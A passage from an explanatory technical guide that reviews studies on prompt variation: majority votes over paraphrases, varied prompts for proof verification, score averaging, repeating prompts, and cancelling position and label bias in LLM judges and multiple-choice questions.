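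A second version of the method gave the model eight examples of paraphrases that had raised the share of correct paths by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-3.5 then scored 80.2% on GSM8K and 60.0% on MATH, but finding such examples requires problems with known answers. GPT-4 was tested on 100 problems per benchmark and solved zero to four more on each.

Mixing better and worse paraphrases can help because, the researchers found, paraphrases that lowered the share of right paths mostly scattered the answers, while good ones concentrated them. Suppose one paraphrase gets 14 right answers out of 20 and another gets only two. If the second paraphrase's 18 wrong answers are scattered, the right answer wins with 16 votes. If all 18 are the same, that wrong answer wins by 18 to 16. The explanation therefore fits arithmetic, where errors scatter, better than it fits questions with one popular wrong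 answer.

### Majority votes on thirteen models

Faghih and colleagues computed majority votes for the 13 models and four benchmarks whose mismatch rates appeared earlier. The vote was less accurate than the original wording in 39 of the 52 comparisons, equally accurate in five and more accurate in eight. Most of the differences were small. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the original wording, the average wording and the vote.

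| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6 / 77.3 / 82.1 | 52.3 / 51.0 / 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 / 89.2 / 93.2 | 56.6 / 55.8 / 56.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 / 89.7 / 93.6 | 76.3 / 73.7 / 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 84.9 / 80.0 / 83.8 | 30.9 / 28.8 / 26.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 93.2 / 87.0 / 91.6 | 47.4 / 49.9 / 50.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2 / 88.9 / 92.4 | 65.2 / 61.3 / 62.4 |

On GSM8K, the vote beat the average wording by two to five points for all 13 models. Voting therefore removed errors, but mostly ones that the paraphrases had introduced. Only GPT-3.5 did better on GSM8K with the vote than with the original wording, and Zhou and colleagues reported their gain on GSM8K for the same model. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the benefit may not extend to stronger models.

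The two studies also made different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared two votes, each over 40 sampled answers. Faghih and colleagues compared a vote over one answer per wording with a single answer to the original wording, and generated every answer without random sampling. The vote usually did worse than the single answer, even though it used more answers.

Two features of the later study may make voting look worse than it would be in practice. On the factual questions, the vote counted the judges' labels instead of the answers themselves, which grouped all wrong answers together. If two wordings return the right name and three return different wrong names, a vote over names would pick the right one, but a vote over labels would count the result as wrong. Also, if the models had seen the original problems in training, the original wording had an advantage it would not have on a team's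 own questions.

These results are a reason not to routinely replace answers in the team's database with the result of a vote over paraphrases. A split vote is still useful for flagging answers that may be unreliable. If the team does vote, it should include the original answer in the vote and keep it if the vote is tied, because the original wording was usually at least as good as its paraphrases.

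### Prompts that differ in more than wording

Larger gains have come from prompts that tell the model to approach the task in different ways. In *Dipper*, Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024) began with seven instructions, including "Let's think step-by-step to find the answer", one to rephrase the question before responding, and one to answer as a scientist would. They gave these to Qwen2-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and took a vote of seven answers on each of 480 problems from MATH.

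| How the seven answers arise | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added instruction, seven repeats | 55.8% |
| One of the instructions, seven repeats (average over the instructions) | 56.6% |
| Each instruction once | 57.3% |

About half of the improvement came from including any instruction. The other half came from mixing the instructions, which added 0.8 points, or fewer than four problems out of 480.

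The full method chooses the instructions more carefully. GPT-4o wrote 200 of them, and the researchers measured the accuracy $u_i$ of each instruction on 20 problems with known answers. They then built up the set one instruction at a time, each time adding the one that most increased the score

$$\ln \det(RR^{\mathsf T}) + \alpha \sum_i u_i$$

Each row of $R$ is the embedding of one chosen instruction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of accuracy relative to variety. The determinant is large when the embeddings point in different directions. For two instructions with similarity $c$, it equals $1 - c^2$, which is 0.91 when $c = 0.3$ and 0.10 when $c = 0.95$. Five rewordings of "think step by step" have a small determinant, so the method tends not to choose paraphrases of the same instruction.

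With nine votes on MATH, Qwen3-1.7B reached 54.5% with the selected instructions and 51.7% with repeats of one prompt. Drawing instructions at random, with better odds for the more accurate ones, gave 53.5%, so most of the gain did not need the formula. Selection mattered more when Llama-3.1-8B had to sort words. Repeats of one prompt scored 46.0%, the nine instructions with the best individual accuracy scored 33.8%, and the set chosen for both accuracy and variety scored 50.0%. Twenty test problems are too few to rank 200 instructions reliably, so many of the top-ranked instructions will have scored well by luck.

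The clearest recent success is in checking proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems were correct, and human experts had graded the same proofs. The smaller open models too often accepted flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty step in their own reasoning or supplied a missing argument without marking the gap as an error.

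In one study, an AI coding agent searched for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest single prompt, the model found the right error in 108 of them. Across 12 prompts, it found the right error at least once in 137. But a rule that rejected a proof whenever the model objected under any prompt would reject far too many correct proofs, because some of these prompts alone led the model to reject more than a third of them.

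A second search therefore looked for a set of prompts and a voting rule that would work well on both kinds of proof. The resulting method makes 12 calls, running a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each. The specialised prompts include one for finding the first invalid step, one for checking the conditions of every theorem that the proof uses, and one for comparing what the proof shows with what the problem requires. The program accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

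On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs that the model accepts and the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. The share of proofs on which three runs gave the same verdict rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. Other models improved too, although the search had used only GPT-OSS-120B.

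Twelve calls might beat one even with the same prompt, so Naik and colleagues also ran the best single prompt 12 times, using the voting threshold that turned out to work best for it. The varied prompts were more accurate and more repeatable than this repeated prompt on both models tested. Merging all their instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary grading prompt.

Varied prompts can make a verdict more repeatable. Suppose a check consists of twelve runs and accepts a proof if at least eight of them accept it. If every run uses the same prompt, and that prompt accepts the proof half of the time, the check accepts the proof 19% of the time, so two checks disagree 31% of the time. Now suppose each run uses a different prompt, and six of the prompts accept the proof 95% of the time while the other six accept it 5% of the time. The average acceptance rate is still 50%,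 but the check accepts the proof about 2.5% of the time, so two checks disagree only 5% of the time.

Repeatability alone would not make the verdicts more accurate. The gain in accuracy probably comes from the content of the prompts, which direct the model's attention to different faults. Because the prompts are not paraphrases, this result is little evidence about the effect of rewording one grading instruction in 12 ways. It suggests that when a task has several known ways of going wrong, writing one prompt for each would be a better use of the team's budget.

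### Picking the best answer instead of the most common

Some tasks have a verifier, which is a way to recognise a right answer, such as running a program against tests or substituting a solution back into its equation. The user can then generate many answers and keep one that passes, a method known as best-of-N. Variety among the answers is much more valuable with this method than in a vote.

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about this case. Let $F_{\text{orig}}(N)$ be the share of questions on which all $N$ attempts with the original prompt fail, and $F_{\text{var}}(N)$ the share on which $N$ attempts with randomly chosen variants all fail. Let $B_{\text{orig}}$ and $B_{\text{var}}$ be the shares that would stay unsolved after any number of attempts. Then

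$$F_{\text{var}}(N) \le \frac{F_{\text{orig}}(N) - B_{\text{orig}}}{1 + C_N} + B_{\text{var}}, \qquad B_{\text{var}} \le B_{\text{orig}}$$

where $C_N$ grows at least in proportion to $\mu^2 N/(1+\epsilon)$, the expression from the discussion of variety and faithfulness. Varied prompts thus reduce the failures that more attempts could cure, and they may also solve some questions that the original prompt never would. The theorem assumes that the variants differ in how likely they are to fail on a given question, and that no variant is much worse than the original over all questions.

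An invented example shows how large the advantage can be, and why a vote can lose it. Two wordings are equally good overall, but each suits a different half of the questions. A wording produces the right answer 60% of the time on questions that suit it and 10% of the time on the others. Ten attempts with one wording all fail on this share of the questions:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.4^{10} + 0.9^{10}\right) \approx 17\%$$

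Five attempts with each wording all fail with probability $0.4^5 \times 0.9^5$, or 0.6%. With a verifier, mixing the wordings is a huge improvement.

Without a verifier, mixing wordings can help or harm a vote, depending on which answer gets the most votes. Suppose that each question has one tempting wrong answer, and that two wordings each suit a different half of the questions. Each wording gives the right answer 60% of the time on the half that suits it and 10% of the time on the other half. With many answers from one wording, the vote is right on half the questions. With an equal mix of both wordings, the right answer gets only 35% of the votes on every question, so the vote is always wrong. If the 10% were 45% instead, the right answer would get 52.5% of the votes on every question, and the mixed vote would always be right.

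Wang and colleagues state that, as the number of answers grows, best-of-N succeeds whenever the right answer has any chance of being generated, while a vote succeeds only if the right answer is the single most likely one. That would explain why variety brought no consistent gain in their test with majority voting.

The quality of the verifier then limits the results. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini rate its own solutions, and varied prompts still helped. But they counted a problem as solved if any of the ten highest-rated solutions was right, and someone who needs one answer would have to choose among the ten. Stronger models also gain less. On 164 programming problems with 100 attempts each, adding solution ideas from four models raised the share solved from 90.9% to 96.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 96.3% to 98.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

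### Averaging scores

The evidence for combining different wordings is better when the answers are scores. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen large language model scores*, Thelwall (2026) had models read the titles and abstracts of 2,780 health and life science articles and rate their research quality from one to four stars. The main model, Google's open model Gemma3 27B, received 58 similar prompts in about 1.7 million queries. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint of the same title. The preprint compares the models' scores with one expert's scores by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the articles in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

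Gemma3 gave almost every article three stars. In one run, 2,643 articles got three stars, 102 got two and 35 got four. A vote over several runs would leave most articles tied. An average can still separate them because it includes the occasional different score, which carries information about whether the model tends to rate an article above or below three. If five runs give one article 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 stars and another 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, both get three stars by vote, but their averages are 3.2 and 2.6.

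The fairest test of rewording compared two averages, each based on ten scores per article. One came from ten runs of a single prompt, and the other from ten runs spread over three or four prompts that differed only in words such as "score", "rate" and "grade". Excluding one group of prompts with many missing scores, the mixed average had the higher correlation in all 15 groups, by 0.01 to 0.05. In about two thirds of the groups, it also beat the best single prompt. Since a user without expert scores can't tell which prompt is best, mixing them is a sensible default.

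Other changes to the prompt had larger effects. With Gemma3, prompts requiring the score to be "based on the title and abstract" reached correlations of only about 0.2, while similar prompts without the phrase reached about 0.35. Averaging over synonyms would not have made up for the difference.

Five other models scored every article once with each of the 58 prompts.

| Model | Average single prompt | Best single prompt | Average of all 58 scores |
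|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.186 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Magistral Small | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.286 |

The combined score beat the best single prompt for every model, but this compares 58 scores with one. Averaging would raise the correlation even if all 58 prompts were identical, provided the answers varied. In theory, averaging $k$ equally good scores multiplies their correlation with the truth by $\sqrt{k_{\text{eff}}}$, where $k_{\text{eff}}$ is the equivalent number of independent scores. The rise from 0.224 to 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 corresponds to about 3.5 independent scores, and the rise for GPT-4.1 mini to only 1.7. Most of the 58 scores therefore repeated information from the others, and far fewer prompts might have done nearly as well. Only the Gemma3 test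 shows that varying the wording improves on repeating the same prompt.

Averaging over different prompts was the only strategy that worked for all six models, while the best wording differed between models. The prompts that worked best with Gemma3 tended to work worst with GPT-4.1 mini (the correlation between the two models' results was −0.68). The choice of prompt made little difference with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

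Thelwall reports that allowing fractional scores such as 2.5 stars helped most of the models, even though nearly all the expert's scores were whole numbers. With Gemma3, one such prompt produced a different score on 29% of repeats, compared with 3% to 5% for similar prompts that listed only whole stars, so each repeat added more information to the average. But with GPT-4.1 mini, the prompts that asked for fractions did worse than the others. A team that changes its model can keep averaging over wordings but should retest whether to ask for fractions.

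## Giving the model several wordings in one prompt

Voting and averaging need a separate call for every wording. A cheaper method puts all the wordings into one prompt and takes a single answer. For the team with 1,000 questions, that means 1,000 calls instead of 5,000, though each prompt is longer. Such a prompt might read:

> The three questions below ask for the same fact. Read all of them to work out what the user wants, then answer once, with a year only. If you don't know, write "unknown".
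>
> - When was the Sydney Harbour Bridge built?
> - In what year did builders finish the Sydney Harbour Bridge?
> - When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open to traffic?

The first wording is ambiguous, because work on the bridge began in 1923 and it opened in 1932. Given only this wording, a model might answer with either year, but the other two wordings rule out 1923. However, only someone who knows that the database should record the opening year can write such wordings. If a model takes "built" to mean "started", its own paraphrases will repeat that misreading.

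With only one answer, the team also can't take a vote or measure disagreement as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Asking the model to answer each wording in turn within one reply doesn't solve this, because the model generates each answer from text that already contains the earlier ones. Once it has written "1923", it is likely to write it again. The team could run the combined prompt several times with different sets of wordings, but the extra runs would use up the savings from combining them.

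### Rephrase and Respond

An early version has the model rewrite the question before answering. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the question "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" She was born in August, the eighth month, but GPT-4 sometimes replied that August is odd. When it explained its answers, it sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days.

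In the one-call version, the prompt tells the model to rephrase and expand the question and then respond. In the two-call version, one model rewrites the question, and the same model or another one answers from both the original and the rewrite.

With the one-call version, GPT-4's average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 65.0% to 89.8%. On the even-month questions, where guessing would get about half right, it rose from 58% to 84%. The largest gain, from 21% to 87%, came on a task that asks the model to join the last letters of four names. On CommonsenseQA, where the original questions were clearer, accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 85.5%, a difference of three questions out of 220.

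Clearer wording may explain the even-month result, but it is a less convincing explanation for the result with names, because the instruction to join their last letters is not ambiguous. An expanded question can spell out steps of the solution, such as taking each name's last letter and putting the letters in order, so part of the gain probably comes from extra reasoning.

Weaker models benefited less. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, even did slightly worse when asked whether sentences about sport were plausible. Vicuna did better when GPT-4 rewrote the questions, getting 55.0% right on CommonsenseQA compared with 51.4% using its own rewrites.

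### Adding equivalent questions

Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, a paper from the NAACL conference, tested prompts that contained five equivalent questions besides the one to answer. They used two datasets:

- **QR** supplied 762 questions, each with five others that people had marked as equivalent. Paid annotators judged the answers.
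- **PopQA-TP** supplied 5,518 groups of ten paraphrases. Five went into the prompt as context, and the model had to answer each of the other five in turn. A program compared the answers with a list of accepted names.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | QR, question alone | QR, five added | PopQA-TP, question alone | PopQA-TP, five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78.5 | 81.1 | 16.7 | 20.3 |
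| Llama2-70B | 77.7 | 84.4 | 15.7 | 17.4 |
| Phi3-mini | 68.8 | 71.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Smaug-72B | 83.6 | 72.3 | 13.9 | 18.4 |

Seven of the eight comparisons favour the added questions. The exception is a large drop of 11 points for Smaug on QR. In the three failures printed in the paper, Smaug answered the plain question but declined to answer when the prompt included the equivalents. One of these questions was who the best soccer player in the world is, and another was when humans will probably become extinct. "I don't know" is a reasonable reply to both, but it counted as a failure.

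The prompt with the added questions also had different instructions. The plain prompt described the model as a question-answering system, while the longer one described it as a system for frequently asked questions and told it to be concise and to use the context to clarify ambiguous questions. These differences may account for some of the gains.

Answers also became more consistent. For Mixtral on PopQA-TP, the average similarity between answers to equivalent questions rose from 53 to 81, on a scale where 100 means identical in meaning. Part of this rise comes from the test's design, because the five prompts for each group shared the same five added questions and differed only in the last question.

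Greater consistency can come with more right answers, but it can also make some errors harder to detect. The number of groups in which Mixtral got some wordings right and others wrong fell from 868 to 263. The number with five right answers rose from 621 to 1,059, but the number with five wrong answers also rose, from 4,029 to 4,196. In some groups where comparing wordings might have exposed an error before, Mixtral apparently now got all five wrong.

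A team usually won't have five hand-checked equivalent wordings for every question, so Lauriola and colleagues tried three automatic sources of these with Mixtral on 500 questions from four public datasets.

| Source of the added questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| Mixtral considers paraphrases and answers in one call | 75.3% |
| Mixtral writes five in a separate call | 78.0% |
| A search of 38 million stored questions | 79.3% |

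The one-call version gained only 1.8 points, or about nine questions, which could easily be chance. The search did best, perhaps because it didn't always return paraphrases. For "is it dangerous to eat expired yogurt?", it found a question about how long yogurt stays safe after its expiry date. That points the model towards a relevant fact, much as the solution ideas in the earlier programming tests did, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of rewording alone.

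### Repeating the question word for word

Making a prompt longer might help even if the added text only repeats the existing wording. A model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so if a prompt lists the options of a multiple-choice question before the question itself, the model processes the options without access to the question. If the prompt contains a second copy of everything, the model can use the full question when processing each token in that copy.

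Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. When they told the models not to reason, repetition produced statistically significant gains in 47 of 70 tests and no significant losses. At their significance threshold, chance alone would produce three or four gains. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gains came from the repeated content rather than the added length.

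However, half of the tests were designed in ways that favoured the method. In 21 of them the answer options came before the question, and another 14 used two tasks that the researchers had designed to show the benefit. On one of those tasks, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21% right with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two.

Repetition did not lengthen the answers, and it slowed responses only for Claude models with very long prompts. It doubles the input, which raises the price for users who pay by the token. The benefit mostly disappears when a model reasons before answering. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, they found five gains, one loss and 22 ties. They suggest this is because a model's reasoning often starts by restating the question.

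Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating a text prompt raised the model's score by 3.1 points when it answered directly and by 0.7 when it could reason first. Images are different because a model can restate a question in its written reasoning but can't change how it processed an earlier image. Repeating both the image and the question raised the average score of each of the 12 models tested by 0.1 to 1.7 points, even though the prompts allowed reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gained 1.1 to 1.7 points.

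These results suggest a control for any test of several wordings in one prompt: the original question, repeated as many times as there are wordings. Lauriola and colleagues did not include one. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, ran both conditions. They gave five models a passage of text and a question about it, using 500 questions from each of three datasets. The models wrote the paraphrases themselves. Averaging the published accuracies over models and datasets gives:

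| After the passage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question once | 73.7% |
| The question five times | 73.5% |
| The question and four paraphrases | 72.8% |

Neither paraphrases nor exact copies helped, and paraphrases did slightly worse. Going from one wording to five lowered accuracy in eight of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and raised it in two. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 73% to 69% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Shaier and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may introduce noise.

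This doesn't directly contradict the gains in the NAACL paper, where the models had to answer from memory. A passage that contains the answer leaves less room for improvement. When Shaier and colleagues removed the passage and repeated the question verbatim five times, Llama-3.1 8B improved on all three datasets, for example from 24% to 30% on HotpotQA. They found no significant effect overall, but their test pooled all models and conditions, so it could have missed an effect in one model. They did not try paraphrases without a passage.

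### More right answers and many more wrong ones

Faghih and colleagues tested paraphrasing on a subset of SimpleQA, where questions come without a passage. In a single call, they told each model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand it better, and then give one final answer. A two-call version performed about the same in early tests. They report that the method improved results for six of seven models and describe it as a way to recover latent knowledge.

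The table covers all the answers. Each cell gives the percentage with the original prompt, then with self-paraphrasing. The last column is the share of attempted questions that the model got right, which is right / (right + wrong).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
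| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21 → 16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

Per 1,000 questions, GPT-3.5 gave 31 more right answers and 287 more wrong ones, and Qwen-2.5 gave six more right answers and 194 more wrong ones. The six "improved" models all declined less often, and five of them produced at least seven extra wrong answers for every extra right one. Only GPT-4.1 gained right answers with almost no extra wrong ones, and its net gain was only 2.4 points. By comparison, for about one in eight of all the questions, the original wording had failed but at least one paraphrase, asked separately, had produced a right answer.

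GPT-4o is the one model that the paper's count treats as a failure, since its right answers fell. But it also gave fewer wrong answers, and the answers that it did give were right more often. Which model did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and declining is worth 0. If $\Delta R$ and $\Delta W$ are the changes in right and wrong answers, the change in total value is

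$$\Delta R - c\,\Delta W$$

For GPT-3.5, this is negative once $c$ exceeds $31/287$, or about 0.11, so self-paraphrasing makes the model worse unless a wrong answer does less than about a ninth as much harm as a right one does good. GPT-4o gave 25 fewer right answers and 66 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions, so self-paraphrasing improves it once $c$ exceeds 0.38. For a database that nobody will check again, $c$ is probably well above both figures.

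It is unclear how much of the change came from the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues publish the self-paraphrasing prompt but not the original one, so the two may have differed in other ways. The published prompt calls the model a careful, factual assistant and twice tells it to say so when it doesn't know. If the original prompt lacked these instructions, they might explain why GPT-4o declined to answer more often, but they are unlikely to explain why the other six models declined less often.

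A model that attempts questions it used to decline is attempting harder ones, and would probably get more of them wrong under any prompt. So a fall in accuracy among attempted questions doesn't mean the paraphrases damaged the model's knowledge either. To separate willingness to guess from better understanding, a team can run the original question with an instruction to always give a best guess, and count right, wrong and declined answers separately under each prompt. If that instruction alone raises GPT-3.5 from 9% right to 12%, the paraphrases have added nothing.

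## Cancelling order effects in multiple choice and grading

Order effects are often more regular than the effects of paraphrasing, which can push an answer in any direction unpredictably. Many models are biased toward whichever option comes first or has the letter A. By varying the order, a team can give every option the same advantage so that the advantages cancel, even if it doesn't know how strong the bias is.

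Position bias is a preference for a place in the list, such as first or last, while label bias is a preference for a letter, regardless of the option's text. The two are hard to tell apart because the first option is normally A. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated them for GPT-3.5 by measuring how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters so that B could label any position, but only 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice. Most of GPT-3.5's bias therefore came from the letters. On legal questions, however, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the letter. Moving an option changes both its position and its letter, so a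 team can cancel both biases without knowing which is stronger.

### Why balanced orders cancel the bias

The simplest case is a judge, a model that reads two answers and names the better one. Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. Testing only one order would make A the winner if it came first and B the winner if A came second. Averaged over both orders, the judge prefers A 60% of the time, and coming first raises either answer's rate 20 percentage points above its average.

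Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that two orders are enough to separate quality from position if the bias is additive. Let $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log odds that the judge prefers A, $q$ the part that comes from the answers themselves, and $b$ the advantage of first place. Then

$$\ell_{\text{A first}} = q + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{A second}} = q - b, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ell_{\text{A first}} + \ell_{\text{A second}}\right)$$

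In the example, the log odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average is 0.49, which corresponds to 62%, close to the plain average of 60%. Under this model, the plain average always favours the same answer as $q$, but it understates the preference when the bias is strong.

Rewording the judge's instructions doesn't cancel the order effect. If the team writes five versions and keeps A first in all of them, $b$ stays in every result. The five versions may all give about 80%, and the team could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Choosing the order at random for each call is better, but the two orders balance only in the long run. In four calls, each answer comes first exactly twice only 37.5% of the time.

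### Swapping the answers shown to a judge

The usual procedure takes two calls:

1. Show the judge the question with answer A first and record its verdict.
2. Show the same question with answer B first.
3. Translate both verdicts from positions back to answers. In the second call, a vote for "the first answer" is a vote for B.
4. If both verdicts name the same answer, that answer wins. If they conflict, record a tie.

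With the judge above and independent calls, A wins in both orders with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, B wins in both with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, and the other 56% are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's score is again 60%. Two runs in the same order would already disagree 40% of the time on average, so by the formula used earlier for wording and noise, order adds only 16 points to the tie rate. A judge this noisy needs several runs in each order.

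In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported strong position bias in Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current judges are more consistent, but order still affects their verdicts. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. The two verdicts matched on 89.4% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78.5% for GPT-6 Luna. Small models can be much less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the verdict failed to reverse properly when the answers were swapped on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B.

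Some of these conflicts are sampling noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that identical repeats changed about 3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 6% to 8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For other judges, noise explains almost none of the conflicts. Han and Kim repeated the whole two-order procedure on 500 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same result every time, although its verdicts in the two orders conflicted on 14% of all pairs.

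Measuring the lean once and correcting for it, instead of swapping every pair, could fail because the lean can change direction between tasks. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts for readability, 97% of its conflicting verdicts favoured the text shown first. When it compared student essays, only 3% did. Swapping avoids this problem because $b$ only has to be the same in the two calls about one pair, and can differ in size or direction between pairs.

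### When to record a tie or call a person

If swapping the order of two answers flips a judge's verdict, and one answer is better, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) found with four small open models that keeping the first verdict in such cases was no better than tossing a coin. The first verdict was right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where swapping changed the verdict, and on 60% to 69% of the pairs where it didn't.

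Recording a flip as a tie is right when the team wants to rank systems over many pairs. Flips happen mostly when the two answers are close in quality, so a tie barely affects the ranking. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest. Flips on pairs with an obvious winner are more worrying because they suggest that the judge can't do the task. A person should then review the judge as well as the pair.

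A team that needs a decision on every pair still has to make one after a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the swap rule with five judges on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people could also call a tie, agreement with people rose by 1 to 5 points. On LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better, it fell by 1.5 to 11 points. Much of that drop comes from the scoring, because a tie on LLMBar always counts as wrong, while a single verdict would be right half the time on pairs where the order decides it. But a team checking which of two answers is correct can't use a tie either, so it should send the conflicting pairs to a person.

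A better prompt can reduce the number of such pairs. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts produced ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik also asked it to reason step by step and score five criteria, ties fell to 12.5%, and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

### Rotating the options

Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option in every position once. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give the example of a question about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure:

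| Call | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flashlights and batteries | Hats and sunscreen | Raincoats and umbrellas | Insect spray and jackets |
| 2 | Hats and sunscreen | Raincoats and umbrellas | Insect spray and jackets | Flashlights and batteries |
| 3 | Raincoats and umbrellas | Insect spray and jackets | Flashlights and batteries | Hats and sunscreen |
| 4 | Insect spray and jackets | Flashlights and batteries | Hats and sunscreen | Raincoats and umbrellas |

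A heavily compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B answered A in all four calls. A majority vote would be useless here, because each option was listed as A once and so gets one vote. But the right answer still had the highest average probability over the four calls, with 38% for the flashlights and 24% for the next option.

The algebra is the same as for the judge. Let $s_i$ be the score that option $i$ earns by its content and $b_L$ the bonus for letter $L$. If $L(i,r)$ is the letter of option $i$ in rotation $r$, its average score is

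$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=1}^{4}\left(s_i + b_{L(i,r)}\right) = s_i + \frac{b_A + b_B + b_C + b_D}{4}$$

Every option receives the same bonus, so the bonus can't change which one wins. The cancellation is exact for averages of log probabilities and approximate for averages of probabilities. If the provider returns only text, the team has to count votes and should treat an even split as no answer.

Averaging over four rotations raised the accuracy of the uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B from 49.4% to 54.8%, and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 67.4% to 71.2%. Some order effects remained. When Khan and colleagues repeated the procedure with the list reversed, the averaged answer changed on 19% of the questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Rotation puts each option in every position equally often, but it keeps most options next to the same neighbours. For example, the hats follow the flashlights in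 three of the four calls.

The number of calls rises with the number of options, so ten options need ten calls. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) found that longer lists also make models more sensitive to order, so cancelling order effects matters more when it takes more calls.

Whether four calls are worth making depends on the model and the language. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions four times, with the right answer always first in one run, always second in another, and so on. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

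| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Japanese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

The gap between the best and worst of four results is never negative, so chance alone could produce the smallest gaps. For a strong model that reasons in English, rotation will often be a waste of money. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of 1,037 questions from a law school entrance test changed GPT-5's accuracy only from 98.8% to 98.7%. Rotation is more worthwhile for small models and for other languages.

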